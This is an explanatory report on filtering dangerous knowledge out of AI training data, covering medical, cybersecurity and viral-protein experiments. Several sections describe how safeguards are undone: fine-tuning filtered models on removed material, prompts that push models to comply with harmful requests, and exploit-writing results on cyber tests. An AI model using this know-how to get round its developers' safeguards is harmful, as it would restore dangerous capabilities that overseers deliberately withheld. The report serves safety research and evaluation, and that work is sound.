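For the largest models tested, the slowdown was about 30-fold with document filtering and more than 7,000-fold with token removal, so an unfiltered model could match the token-filtered one on medical text with less than 1/7,000 of the computing.

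The 7,000-fold slowdown calls for some caution because it appears to depend on extending the trend to unfiltered models smaller than any Rathi and Radford trained. They increased the training data in proportion to model size, so compute grew roughly with the square of the size, and their largest model used nearly 900 times as much compute as their smallest. The 30-fold figure lies within that range. Token removal also means that a model is never trained to predict medical words, so it will predict medical text very badly even if it has learned some of the ideas. This is one reason the researchers also tested their largest models with questions.

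The slowdown also doesn't measure how much work an attacker would have to do, because an attacker can fine-tune the filtered model instead of training a new one. At 1.8 billion parameters, undoing document filtering took 1.5 times as much medical text as undoing a standard unlearning method, and undoing token removal took 13 times as much. Token removal was still by far the strongest of the three safeguards, but its advantage was much smaller than the 7,000-fold slowdown.

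The token-filtered models did slightly worse than the unfiltered model on biology exam questions and about as well on other sciences and the humanities. These results depended partly on where the researchers drew the boundary. They counted human physiology, immunology, pathology, virology and medical genetics as medicine, so several of the subjects in which filtering was most likely to lower scores were among those they wanted to remove. They left in epidemiology, public health and psychology.

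The medical experiment by Glarou and Jaggi makes the advantage of token filtering look less certain. For their largest model, token filtering raised the error on medical answers by 3.04 and on biology answers by 1.01, while document filtering raised them by 1.27 and 0.44. With both methods, the increase for biology was about a third of the increase for medicine, so token filtering had a stronger effect but was not clearly more selective. Glarou and Jaggi compared only one setting of each method at this model size, whereas Rathi and Radford compared many at theirs, so the result is more a reason for further tests than a refutation.

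### When the labels are wrong

Every filter misses some documents, and these weaken it out of proportion to their number. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, measured this in an experiment where they knew the correct label for every document. Using simple children's stories in English and Spanish, they tried to keep a model with 64 million parameters from learning Spanish. They deliberately left some Spanish stories in the training data, as an imperfect filter would, and even a few made the model much better at predicting Spanish.

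Rathi and Radford found the same pattern by randomly reversing some of their classifier's decisions. A small increase in the error rate made filtering much less effective when the rate was low, but made less difference when it was already high. A model learns most from its first examples of something new, so the last few per cent of recall can matter more than going from 50 to 80 per cent. Rathi and Radford's best classifier still differed from the labels in about 11 per cent of cases.

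A filter's misses probably do less harm when they are random than when they are concentrated in one kind of document. If a filter misses 5 per cent of dangerous documents at random, the model is trained on a little of every dangerous topic. A real filter is more likely to miss all the documents of one kind, such as those in a language its developers didn't test or those that use unfamiliar terms. The model could then learn one topic almost completely even though the filter's overall recall was high. Developers should therefore measure recall separately for each language, type of document and topic in the definition.

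A developer with an imperfect classifier can compensate by lowering the threshold for removal. Rathi and Radford found that removing a larger share of the tokens gave a better balance between removing medical knowledge and keeping other knowledge, if the model was large enough. An aggressive filter removes nearly all of the text on the unwanted subject but only part of the text on other subjects, and a large model can learn those other subjects from what remains. But the more aggressive filters also lowered performance on everything else. This strategy is better at preserving common knowledge, which appears in many documents, than knowledge of a specialised field with little text to spare.

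Experts don't have to label every word. Rathi and Radford trained token classifiers using only a label for each sentence or document, and these worked nearly as well as the classifier trained on detailed labels. Token classifiers trained on a weaker model's labels could also outperform that model, while document classifiers trained this way did worse than the model that produced their labels. Experts could therefore spend their time judging doubtful passages instead of marking individual words.

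Errors also matter less if the filter covers all of training. When Rathi and Radford began 40 per cent of the way through, filtering was about ten times less effective than when they began at the start. A developer that finds a gap in its filter halfway through training can't expect to make up for it by filtering the remaining data.

### How model size changes the effect

Measured by compute slowdown, filtering became more effective as Rathi and Radford's models grew. With more compute, unfiltered models improved quickly at medicine while filtered models improved slowly, so the gap widened. The 30-fold and 7,000-fold slowdowns are for the largest models, and smaller models had smaller slowdowns.

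Resistance to fine-tuning followed a different pattern. Glarou and Jaggi's document-filtered model with 113 million parameters needed about 130,000 tokens of medical papers to catch up with an unfiltered model of the same size. The model with about one billion parameters needed about 100,000, even though it was pretrained on roughly nine times as much data. With token filtering, the amount rose only from 160,000 tokens for the smaller model to 230,000 for the larger one.

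Larger models might eventually reverse the trend in the slowdown as well. Rathi and Radford point out that a sufficiently capable model could learn a dangerous subject from the few documents that slip through the filter, or from examples it finds with a search tool. Their largest model, at 1.8 billion parameters, was tiny by current standards, and even the models in *Deep Ignorance* had only 6.9 billion. It would be unwise to assume that the trend continues in models hundreds of times larger.

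The labels may become a problem too. Rathi and Radford labeled their data with models that were far more capable than the ones they trained. A company training the world's most capable model has no better model to label its data, and the new model may be able to learn from connections that its annotators don't notice.

### Does a model have to know what it refuses?

The objection that a model must understand a danger to refuse to help with it rests mainly on evidence from toxic text. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained one-billion-parameter models on a fixed amount of clean web text plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, an online forum known for abusive posts.

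The toxic posts made the models more toxic at first. On a test scored from 0 to 100, a model whose training data was 10 per cent toxic scored 49.5, compared with 41.4 for a model trained only on clean text. But the first model's toxicity was easier to suppress. The researchers steered both models by shifting their internal activity away from a direction associated with toxicity. Even weak steering reduced the first model's score to 16.3, while the clean model's fell only to 36.3. The benefit peaked at about 10 per cent toxic text. With ordinary fine-tuning on good examples instead of steering, the benefit almost disappeared, and the first model scored 37.6 against the clean model's 39.3.

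Li, Chen and colleagues think that a model trained on more toxic text represents toxicity more distinctly, so developers can suppress it without disturbing much else. As evidence, they found that simple classifiers detected toxic text more accurately from the internal activity of the model trained on more of it.

Maini and colleagues gave their models safety training, then fine-tuned them on school mathematics, because even harmless fine-tuning can weaken refusals. A model pretrained on unfiltered data then complied with 38.8 per cent of harmful requests. A model pretrained only on documents that scored 0 for harm complied with 43.8 per cent, so the strictest filtering had made the model less safe.

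However, the model didn't need the original harmful text to become safer. When Maini and colleagues added rewritten versions of moderately harmful documents that explained the dangers, compliance fell to 33.6 per cent. Adding example refusals reduced it to 25.1 per cent, and adding moral lessons based on the worst material reduced it to 20 per cent. Minder and colleagues inserted short reflections on a set of values into both harmful and harmless documents. The resulting models resisted jailbreaks better than an unfiltered model or one that learned nothing from the harmful documents. A developer that excludes technical details about weapons can still include text about why weapons are dangerous and why countries ban them.

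Rathi and Radford tested the objection on technical knowledge. They fine-tuned their largest models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary ones, then asked them new questions of both kinds. The model trained with token removal refused health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model and hardly ever refused ordinary questions.

This result held only for token removal, one of the three kinds of filter tested. The model trained with loss masking refused slightly fewer health questions than the unfiltered model. The document-filtered model refused ordinary questions almost as often as health questions, and it did only slightly better when the researchers trained it to produce a single refusal marker instead of a sentence. Most developers filter documents, so refusal training may not work as well for them as it did with token removal.

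Rathi and Radford suggest that the token-filtered model could refuse so well because it only had to detect unfamiliar words. Toxicity is harder to detect this way because abusive sentences consist mostly of ordinary words, and the abuse comes from how they are combined. Refusing based on unfamiliar words is also imprecise. When the researchers tested whether their models' internal activity distinguished neurology from infectious disease, the token-filtered models did much worse than the unfiltered one. A developer could probably train such a model to refuse a whole field, but not to refuse one part and discuss the rest.

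The conflicting results fit O'Brien and colleagues' distinction between precise knowledge, which a filter can withhold, and propensity. Trying to comply with any request is a propensity, like being abusive. A model can develop this tendency from almost any text, so removing the worst examples doesn't remove it.

They tested part of this idea by attacking two models from Maini and colleagues, one trained on unfiltered data and the other on data without toxic and harmful text. The filtered model was only slightly harder to corrupt by fine-tuning, and it was much easier to manipulate with prompts that contained examples of compliance. As the hypothesis predicts, filtering had not given it a lasting tendency to refuse. But the evidence about knowledge came from different models, with different filters and tests. Nobody has compared the effects of removing each kind of text from the training data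 of otherwise identical models, so the distinction is a plausible explanation rather than an established one.

If the distinction is right, a developer needs refusal training even if it filters the data, because refusal is a propensity. An unfiltered model that fails to refuse a dangerous question may give a useful answer. Filtering makes the answer more likely to be wrong, which is less helpful to an attacker but can mislead everyone else. When asked how to tell a cold from Covid, one of Rathi and Radford's document-filtered models replied that colds typically occur below 4°C and Covid below 21°C.

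## Cybersecurity: when defenders need the same knowledge

If filtering makes a model give wrong answers, it can harm people with no interest in anything dangerous, such as ordinary programmers. Any program that handles passwords, payments or messages from strangers has to withstand attacks, and many of the people who write these programs aren't security specialists. An AI developer that excludes text about computer attacks has to consider whether its model will still write secure code for them.

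### An early case for exclusion

In late 2023 ShayBenMoshe, who has a doctorate in mathematics and a background in cybersecurity research, argued for exclusion in *On excluding dangerous information from training*, a short post on the discussion forum LessWrong. The post also covered biology, but all its detailed examples came from cybersecurity.

The proposal was to exclude records of specific software flaws, writing about general classes of flaw, descriptions of computer systems' built-in protections, methods of attack, and material about specialist tools. The author thought a small classifier could easily detect all of this. The material also seemed narrow and self-contained, so a model trained without it should do about as well at everything else. Most legitimate users never need it, so companies would have little reason to insist on including it. Scientists, armed forces and people who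 test systems for weaknesses could train their own narrow models.

Exclusion would make misuse harder because an attacker would need the skill, money and time to train an advanced model, or to obtain the weights of one and fine-tune it. The author also hoped it would limit the damage from an AI system that acted against its developers' wishes. Such a system could still learn about attacks from the internet or invent them, but the author expected models capable of this to arrive later than models that were dangerous for other reasons, which would give safety researchers more time. The measure also looked cheap and simple enough to be a good first test of regulating training data.

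The author assumed that models need many examples to learn anything, so a filter could miss a moderately small share of the text and still work. That assumption looks weaker now. Studying other subjects, Rathi and Radford, and later Shilov and colleagues, found that the first few documents a filter misses do the most to restore what it was supposed to remove.

### The objection about insecure code

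In the comments on *On excluding dangerous information from training*, one reader objected that a model trained without cybersecurity information would write insecure code. If nobody with security knowledge reviewed the code before it went online, attackers could take over the machines running it and use them against other people. Ideally, the model would warn users that it couldn't write secure code and they would switch to a tool that could, but the commenter expected many to ignore the warning because they were in a hurry. Not training the model on code at all would at least avoid this problem, because the model couldn't then write code that seemed to work but had a hidden flaw.

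ShayBenMoshe partly agreed, saying that a model that knew nothing about cybersecurity might well write less secure code. Information about common flaws and how to avoid them should therefore probably stay in the training data, at least for code-completion models. This was a substantial concession, because the original post had proposed excluding information about classes of flaw.

The author still argued that programmers don't need to understand the protections built into an operating system, which work automatically, and certainly don't need methods for defeating them. They also don't need details of flaws that researchers found in particular products over the past few years, although attackers can use those details against computers whose owners haven't installed the fixes. The author knew less about biology but expected a similar separation there.

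Someone then wrote "+1, you convinced me" without saying which argument had convinced them, but also worried that the proposal might distract people from an AI smart enough to learn hacking from scratch. ShayBenMoshe sympathised and agreed that people writing about exclusion should emphasise this limit. Nobody in the discussion withdrew the objection about insecure code.

The disagreement between the two sides narrowed to whether a developer could teach a model that writes code to avoid common mistakes without also teaching it to attack. Both sides wanted the model to know about those mistakes. It is possible to sort documents along these lines, as Li and colleagues did when they collected detailed attack instructions but left out general textbooks. It is harder to establish whether a model trained without such instructions would write worse code.

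### Removing flawed code

ShayBenMoshe also suggested, in passing, that unsafe examples in the training data might cause a model to write unsafe code. If so, excluding some kinds of content would make its code safer.

Xia and Alalfi (2025), in *Taught by the Flawed*, tested this on a small scale. They took 113,811 functions (short, self-contained pieces of a program) from public Python code. A scanning tool flagged 6,965 of them, about 6 per cent, for common security mistakes. The researchers trained one copy of an existing code model on all the functions and another on only the unflagged ones. They asked both copies to write five functions of a kind in which programmers often make security mistakes.

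For three of the five requests, neither copy of the model produced anything coherent enough to assess for security. For a fourth, both wrote safe, working code. The fifth was for a function that looks up a user in a database. The copy trained on everything wrote a version that the scanner flagged, while the other attempted the recommended safe form, and both versions needed correcting before they would run. The researchers made each request three times, but each copy gave the same answer every time, so the whole difference in security comes from this one function. Xia and Alalfi describe their evidence as weak. Both copies also started from a model already trained on other code, which may have included the same mistakes.

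Their filter also differed greatly from the one in the forum post. Removing flawed code leaves articles about security in the corpus. A filter for attack methods would leave in most flawed code, because it looks like any other code and the programmers who wrote it usually didn't know it was flawed. A developer could use either filter or both. Removing flawed code could even hurt defenders, who often need a model to recognise mistakes in other people's programs. Xia and Alalfi tested only how well their models wrote new code, not how well they found such mistakes.

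### Knowing the rules and following them

The objection about insecure code depends on models using the security knowledge they have. Patir, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, tested the knowledge and the code separately. They used language models to turn 456 published rules for secure programming into 6,382 questions about what each rule requires, why breaking it creates a flaw, how to apply it, and when it is relevant. The four systems they tested had average scores between 86.2 and 96.5 per cent on each of three collections of rules.

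The researchers then had models write 119 short programs and 392 web applications. They checked whether each one worked and whether it withstood a test attack. The results below are for Qwen2.5-14B, an open-weight model, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini, a closed OpenAI model for programming:

| System | Short programs that worked | Short programs that worked and were secure | Web applications that worked | Web applications that worked and were secure |
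|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 68.9% | 41.2% | 12.8% | 3.8% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | 84.9% | 60.5% | 52.6% | 34.2% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini with programming tools | 96.6% | 91.6% | 58.2% | 41.8% |

The models had clearly learned many security rules that they didn't follow. A simple reminder about security raised the share of GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini's short programs that were both secure and working from 60.5 to 72.3 per cent.

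Other evaluations also suggest that including security information in training isn't enough to make models write secure code. Vallez, Sternfeld and colleagues (2025), in *From Model to Breach*, found that even the latest open-weight models wrote vulnerable code. In a security vendor's report, *Assessing the Security of Using LLMs for Coding* (2026), code passed the vendor's security checks about 56 per cent of the time on average in summer 2026, compared with 55 per cent in its first report, although almost all the code was free of syntax errors. The insecure code that the commenter feared is therefore already common without exclusion, though exclusion could make it worse.

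Some evidence suggests that removing text about attacks from training data would make a model's code less secure. Across ten models, Patir and colleagues found that those with more security knowledge also tended to write more code that was both working and secure. The rank correlation was 0.71 for short programs and 0.63 for web applications, where 1 means the rankings match exactly. The second figure narrowly missed statistical significance. But a stronger model is likely to be better at both answering questions and programming, so the correlation doesn't establish that removing the text would have this effect. Establishing that would require training otherwise identical models with and without the text, then testing the code they write.

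The models' weakest area also suggests that safe coding and attacking draw on some of the same knowledge. On the rules for C and C++, two languages in which programmers manage the computer's memory directly, all four systems did worst on questions about why breaking a rule creates a flaw. In one of the study's examples, a model followed the rule about checking a user's input but checked for the wrong property, so the test attack still worked. Knowing why the rule existed would have helped, and that requires knowing roughly how an attacker would exploit the mistake.

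Patir and colleagues recommend training models on examples that connect an attacker's input to the flaw it reaches and the smallest change that blocks it. They also suggest attacking the code the model writes during training and using the results as feedback. A filter that removed everything about attacks would make the first kind of training difficult. A narrower filter could keep general explanations of why a mistake is dangerous and remove detailed instructions for exploiting it. By the end of the discussion, ShayBenMoshe was defending something close to this narrower filter, which is much more plausible than the original list.

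### What Anthropic left out

The forum post treated attack skills as something a model learns from a narrow body of text. Anthropic's recent models provide some evidence about whether a model can develop them in other ways.

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7, it described experiments during training to selectively reduce the model's cyber capabilities, as ITPro reported. The company's brief description could refer to removing text from the training data, unlearning or changes in post-training. In *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, the blogger thezvi judged the model's cyber abilities similar to those of Opus 4.6, even though its general capabilities had improved. This might mean that the experiments kept cyber skill from rising with everything else, or that they did very little. Outsiders would need a version of Opus 4.7 trained in the usual way to tell which.

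Anthropic described a simpler policy for the next two models in the series, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. According to *Introducing Claude Opus 5*, the company intentionally avoided training either model on cyber tasks. Opus 4.8, released in May 2026, was still somewhat better than Opus 4.7 on most cyber tests. For example, Anthropic reports that Opus 4.8 reproduced 78.8 per cent of a set of known flaws on the first attempt, compared with 73.1 per cent for Opus 4.7.

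Opus 5 followed eight weeks later and was much better. The table gives results from Anthropic's system card for Opus 5, with Mythos 5, the company's strongest cyber model at the time, for comparison. An exploit is a working program that takes advantage of a flaw. Anthropic ran these tests with its usual safeguards off:

| Test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-source targets in which the model found a flaw | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% |
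| Complete exploits for those targets | 0 | 4 | 13 |
| Firefox attempts with at least partial progress | 68.8% | 87.2% | 90.0% |
| Firefox attempts that produced a complete exploit | 8.8% | 52.4% | 88.4% |
| Complete exploits for known flaws in part of Chrome | 2 | 99 | 132 |
| Simulated multi-stage attacks completed | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% |

For the open-source test, Anthropic gave the models about 830 targets from 228 projects and no clues about where the flaws were. Opus 5 found flaws almost as often as Mythos 5 but produced fewer complete exploits, 4 compared with 13, totals also given in press reports (e.g., Quartz, 2026). Both totals are small for so many targets. If the models were equally good at writing exploits, a split at least this uneven would still happen by chance about one time in 20.

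The Firefox test is better evidence of a real difference. Anthropic gave each model 250 attempts to exploit flaws that the browser's makers had since fixed. Mythos 5 made at least partial progress in 225 attempts and produced a complete exploit in 221 of those. Opus 5 made progress nearly as often, in 218 attempts, but produced a complete exploit in only 131.

The UK AI Security Institute found a smaller difference. It tested early versions of Opus 5 on three simulated computer networks that take many connected steps to attack, and judged the model about as capable as Mythos 5. Opus 5 completed one simulation in eight of ten attempts. In a second simulation, which no model had completed, it got one step further than any earlier model, though it was less consistent than Mythos 5. The third simulated an industrial control system, and neither model completed it. No one was actively defending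 the networks, and the institute gave the models a starting point and an objective, so the results apply to weakly protected networks that an attacker has already entered.

### Why this is not a test of exclusion

Opus 5 writes fewer exploits, which thezvi's *Claude Opus 5* attributes partly to Anthropic not training it on cyber tasks. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Nears Mythos 5 on Finding Bugs* also describes Anthropic as presenting the difference as deliberate. Even if both are right, the results wouldn't show what happens when a developer removes text from the training data.

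Developers typically train a model on a task by giving it problems, such as finding a flaw in a practice program, and rewarding successful attempts. A model that never does these cyber exercises can still learn about computer attacks from the articles, manuals and discussions in its pretraining data. Anthropic mentions removing duplicates and using classifiers to filter Opus 5's training data, but its statement about cybersecurity concerns tasks, not documents. Opus 5 may therefore have read a great deal about attacks without practising them. Removing the text as well might have made it much weaker or changed very little.

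Opus 5 and Mythos 5 also differ in other ways. Fable 5, the public version of the same underlying model as Mythos 5, costs twice as much to use as Opus 5. Opus 5 is weaker than Mythos 5 at long biology projects, such as designing proteins. Writing an exploit is also a long task, so a general weakness at long tasks could explain part of the difference in both biology and cybersecurity.

However, Anthropic reports that Opus 5 outperformed every other model, including Fable 5, on Frontier-Bench, a test of difficult software work. Since Opus 5 isn't simply a weaker programmer, a lack of cyber practice is a more plausible explanation for some of the difference in exploits, but nobody outside the company can tell how much. To find out, Anthropic would have to train two copies of the same model, one with cyber tasks and one without.

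Comparing Opus 5 with Opus 4.8 is more useful, because Anthropic avoided training either model on cyber tasks. Complete Firefox exploits still rose from 22 out of 250 with Opus 4.8 to 131 with Opus 5, so deliberate cyber training can't explain the increase. Anthropic attributes it to greater general capability, though some of the ordinary programming tasks in training may also have taught security skills.

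All these models come from Anthropic, so the results don't show whether OpenAI or Google made similar choices. They may not describe Anthropic's current practice either, because the company released Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 in September 2026. Anthropic describes Sonnet 5.5's pretraining data as "large, diverse datasets", which is too general to show whether the policy on cyber training continued.

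### Why coding skill brings security skill with it

Many security flaws are ordinary programming mistakes with unusually serious consequences, as ShayBenMoshe acknowledged. People find them the same way programmers investigate a crash, by reading unfamiliar code, working out what the program will do in a situation its author didn't expect, and running it to check. Anthropic describes an early test in which Opus 5 traced a bug in a popular software tool to its root cause and fixed a case that the community's own repair had missed. A model that can do this for ordinary bugs can probably do it for many security flaws too.

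This would explain why Opus 5 nearly matched Mythos 5 at finding flaws. Exploiting a flaw depends more on specialist knowledge than finding one does, but it also requires planning, keeping track of how a system behaves and recovering from failed attempts. A model gets better at all three by working on long programming tasks.

General skill seems to help defenders in the same way. When Patir and colleagues gave GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini access to files, a command line and a development environment, the share of its short programs that were both working and secure rose from 60.5 to 91.6 per cent. The tools made its code more secure by making it better at building software, without adding to its knowledge of secure programming.

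Ruis and colleagues found that models learn mathematics from many documents that demonstrate a method. If models learn to find flaws in code the same way, an exclusion filter can't easily remove that skill, because the relevant documents include a large part of all the code in the corpus. Removing them would amount to the commenter's extreme option of not training on code, which would make the model useless for programming.

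The hope of gaining time also looks weaker now. The forum post's author expected it to be a while before models could find attack information for themselves or work out attacks without it. Less than three years later, Anthropic was selling Opus 5, which could find flaws and write exploits without deliberate practice at either. This is close to the possibility that worried the second commenter, although Opus 5's training data probably included text about computer security, so it did not learn entirely from scratch.

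### What a filter could still hold back

Excluding text may still reduce a model's specialised knowledge that ordinary programming doesn't teach. Opus 5 fell furthest behind Mythos 5 at completing exploits, the most specialised skill Anthropic tested. This fits the idea that some attack knowledge is separate from general programming, but the evidence concerns practice, and text may matter less than practice.

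Excluding records of particular flaws from training data gives only limited protection, although the records are easy to identify and programmers rarely need to memorise them. Researchers constantly discover new flaws, so even an unfiltered model has to look up the latest ones, and a filtered model with a search tool could look up the older ones too. The user may also supply the information. In the Chrome test, Anthropic gave the models the flawed program and its fix, so they didn't need to have learned about the flaw in training.

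Excluding this material could also affect defenders, who study known flaws to learn which mistakes to look for. Defenders also need to search code for flaws, and Anthropic relaxed one restriction on this when it released Opus 5. Fable 5's screens blocked these searches, but Opus 5 can search source code (the form in which programmers write software) for any user. Anthropic allows this because it considers finding bugs a core part of developing secure software. The screens still block searches of compiled programs (the form in which companies usually distribute software) because people who search those are more often attackers. Anthropic acknowledges that some have innocent reasons, and it lets verified professionals apply for exemptions.

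A training filter could not have made this distinction reliably. The same reasoning helps a model find flaws in both forms of a program, and the form is mainly a clue to who is asking. A screen can use that clue because it examines each request. Anthropic expects Opus 5's cyber screens to intervene about 85 per cent less often than Fable 5's, and it made this change without teaching the model anything new.

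Screens also reduced measured capability far more than avoiding cyber tasks did. With its safeguards on, Opus 4.8 reproduced 1.0 per cent of the known flaws, down from 78.8 per cent, and Anthropic reports that it made no progress on the Firefox test. These tests didn't measure how well the screens withstand someone trying to get past them. But for a company that keeps its weights closed, screening looks like a better way to deal with cyber misuse than removing text that its customers may need.

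A developer that publishes its weights can't rely on screens, so it has more reason to consider exclusion. It could remove detailed instructions for attacks and keep the material that programmers need to avoid mistakes, but it should still expect a strong programming model to be good at finding flaws. If the developer considers that ability too dangerous to release, it would have to withhold the weights or publish a weaker programming model, because filtering out text about attacks probably wouldn't be enough.

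## Biological sequence models: a clear rule with limited durability

Text about computer attacks is hard to separate from ordinary writing about programming. Filtering is much easier for biological sequence models, which learn from protein and genetic sequences instead of prose. Public databases record which organism each sequence came from, so a developer can remove a whole biological group without judging what each sequence could do.

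### What the models learn from

A protein is a chain of smaller molecules called amino acids. Biologists represent each of the 20 common kinds with a letter, so a protein can be written as a string of letters. They write DNA the same way, with four letters for its building blocks, called nucleotides.

Protein language models such as ESM-2 learn to predict hidden amino acids from the rest of the sequence. A genome model may instead predict the next nucleotide, much as a chatbot's underlying model predicts the next word. *Genomic language models could transform medicine but not yet* compares the patterns these models learn, which evolution has left in DNA, to grammar. A mutation that breaks those patterns is more likely to be harmful, so scientists can use the models to look for mutations that cause disease. They can also use some of the models to design new proteins or genomes.

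Biological sequence models need a different threat model from the one for chatbots. According to *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, by Righetti, Lukosiute and Black, biosecurity researchers first distinguished the risk that chatbots could make existing knowledge available to novices from the risk that biological models could help experts design something worse than nature has produced. Those experts are closer to Anthropic's CB-2 team than to a student with a biology degree.

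### What Evo 2 and ESM3-open leave out

The Arc Institute, a nonprofit research organisation in California, released the genome model Evo 2 in February 2025 with NVIDIA and several universities. The developers trained it on over 9.3 trillion nucleotides from bacteria, plants, animals and other organisms. According to Arc Institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code* (2025), they left out pathogens that infect humans and other complex organisms because of possible ethics and safety risks.

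The model's developers left viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi, out of its training data. They kept bacteriophages, which infect only bacteria. Brian Hie, one of the developers, told Zimmer (2026) of the *New York Times*, "We just wanted to be extra careful."

ESM3-open is the small, public version of ESM3, a protein model from the company EvolutionaryScale. It has 1.4 billion parameters, compared with 98 billion for the largest version. According to the company's *Model Card for esm3-sm-open-v1*, the developers removed data related to viruses, along with some proteins from organisms on a US government list of controlled agents and toxins. They also filtered potentially harmful keywords from the part of the model that describes what a protein does. The stated reason was safety. The company had promised in *ESM3* to evaluate risks before releasing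 models and to adopt "precautionary guardrails".

The two rules differ on bacteriophages. Arc kept them in its training data, and its scientists later used Evo 2 to design new ones that might one day help treat antibiotic-resistant infections. EvolutionaryScale's model card describes no such exception. A rule based on a biological category is easy to apply, but someone still has to decide which category to exclude.

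Both exclusions weakened the released models as intended. In Arc Institute's *Evo 2*, a 2026 progress report, the developers write that the model became worse at modelling human viruses and that, in misuse tests, it generated "effectively random" sequences for dangerous viral proteins. ESM3-open became much worse at predicting how mutations affect viral proteins, with little change for other proteins.

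Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025), in *Open-Weight Genome Language Model Safeguards*, call filtering the de facto safeguard of choice for genome models. But most developers of biological models use no safeguard. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* surveyed 1,196 models released since September 2024. Of those that were not leading chatbots, only 1.4 per cent had a documented safeguard, and about a third of these, or roughly six models, had filtered training data.

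### The UK AI Security Institute's experiment

Arc never released a version of Evo 2 trained with the viruses left in, so outside researchers can't measure exactly what the exclusion removed. Maiwald and colleagues, several of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), therefore trained their own matched models for a study published in October 2026. They used the ESM-2 design at five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, and a public collection of about 50 million protein sequences. Every model received the same amount of training.

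They compared an unfiltered model of each size with models trained under up to four exclusion rules, each of which also removed everything covered by the narrower ones:

| What the rule removes | Sequences removed | Share of the collection |
|---|---|---|
| Proteins from virus families that infect humans | 55,929 | 0.11% |
| Proteins from virus families that infect eukaryotes | 130,503 | 0.26% |
| All viral proteins | 434,907 | 0.88% |
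| All viral proteins, and other proteins that closely resemble them | 2,363,337 | 4.77% |

The rule is less clear in the last row. Cells and viruses have many similar proteins, so removing everything that resembles a virus means discarding more than five times as many sequences. At 3 billion parameters, the researchers trained only the unfiltered model and the two with the broadest exclusions.

The researchers gave the models three tasks. In the first, the models filled in hidden amino acids in proteins that were not in their training data. In the second, the models ranked mutations by their likely effect, and the researchers compared the rankings with laboratory measurements. The third tested whether information inside the model could reveal which distant parts of a protein chain touch each other when the protein is folded.

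The table gives the results on viral proteins for the rule that removed all viral proteins and nothing else. A rise in the first score is a loss, as is a fall in the second, on which 1 would mean perfect agreement with the laboratory:

| Parameters | Change in error on hidden amino acids | Change in agreement on mutations |
|---|---|---|
| 8 million | +0.006 | +0.001 |
| 35 million | +0.019 | −0.002 |
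| 150 million | +0.074 | −0.019 |
| 650 million | +0.125 | −0.068 |
| 3 billion | +0.173 | −0.124 |

The error is a logarithm, so a rise of 0.173 means the probability the model typically gave to the correct amino acid fell by about 16 per cent. On non-viral proteins, the error changed by no more than 0.008 at any model size. For mutations, the loss was statistically significant only in the two largest models.

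The effect grew with model size, as it did in language models, because the unfiltered models improved faster. Between the smallest and largest sizes, the filtered models improved only 36 per cent as much as the unfiltered models on viral mutations (95 per cent confidence interval 13 to 60), but 99 per cent as much on non-viral ones. On the third task, filtering lowered the largest model's precision on viral proteins by 2.8 percentage points, while its precision on non-viral proteins rose slightly.

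These exclusions had fewer side effects than those in the language-model experiments, where removing medicine from the training data also worsened performance in related subjects such as biology. Viral proteins seem to have contributed little to what the models learned about other proteins.

### Where the losses fell

The exclusion worked unevenly across virus families, which the average doesn't show. Among families with at least 20 test sequences, one accounted for about 78 per cent of the increase in error in the largest model, and it was also the family that the unfiltered models predicted best. Error tended to increase more for families that the unfiltered model predicted better. Maiwald and colleagues checked that this wasn't an artefact of measuring both quantities on the same sequences.

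This matters for safety because the exclusion weakened the model less on the most worrying viruses than on some others. At 650 million parameters, removing all viral proteins raised the error by 0.361 for human-infecting viruses that appear on none of the official control lists the researchers used, but by only 0.070 for most of the viruses on those lists. The exclusion had the least effect where the unfiltered model was already poor, because the model had less knowledge to lose. ESM-2 is weaker on viruses than several other protein models, so the exclusion might have had a larger effect on a better design.

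Removing more data had diminishing returns. At 650 million parameters, the broadest rule removed 42 times as many sequences as the narrowest but raised the error on viral proteins only 1.6 times as much. The extra breadth had a larger effect in larger models and barely reduced performance on non-viral proteins. Narrower rules mostly affected the families they removed, with little change in the others.

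Maiwald and colleagues trained only one model for each combination of size and rule, so chance could explain some of the smaller differences. They also stopped after less than a third of the steps used to train the original ESM-2. The gap between filtered and unfiltered models was still widening when they stopped, which suggests longer training would have made the exclusion look more effective.

### Putting the viral proteins back

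The researchers then fine-tuned the filtered models on viral proteins like those they had excluded. This restored almost all of the lost performance at every size. The most expensive model to fine-tune, with 3 billion parameters, cost between $47 and $79 in computing, less than half a per cent of the computing used for its original training.

Fine-tuning made the models slightly worse at non-viral proteins. At 650 million parameters, this damage was larger than the damage from filtering, but still small compared with the improvement on viral proteins. It would do little to discourage someone who cared only about viruses.

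Maiwald and colleagues found that larger models needed more data to recover. They had expected the opposite, because larger models often learn more from each example. Larger models did improve faster, but they also had more to regain, which outweighed their faster improvement. In the language-model experiments with whole-document filtering, the amount of data required did not rise with size.

They also tested whether recovery seemed easy only because of the one virus family that accounted for most of the losses. When they left that family out of the fine-tuning data, the models recovered their performance on the other families with a similar amount of fine-tuning.

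Finally, the researchers tested whether the recovered ability was shallow by further training the filtered, recovered and unfiltered versions of the largest model on laboratory measurements of mutations. The recovered and unfiltered versions then performed practically equally, while the filtered version still did worse on viral proteins. Fine-tuning had apparently restored an ability that other work could build on, rather than just improving the score on one test.

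The researchers didn't publish their models, the withheld data or the fine-tuning code, because they recognised that their conclusion could be an information hazard. They tried only one general method of attack and acknowledge that cheaper ones may exist, so $80 is an estimate of how much is enough, not of the minimum. The models' scores also measure only how well they predict viral proteins, and no established test relates that skill to a risk of harm.

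### BioRiskEval's three questions

A year earlier, Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, had proposed a set of tests called BioRiskEval for the same problem in genome models. It asks three questions about a model whose developers excluded viral data:

- How well does it predict the genetic sequences of viruses that infect humans?
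- Can it predict how mutations change what those viruses can do?
- Can it predict how severe an infection a virus causes?

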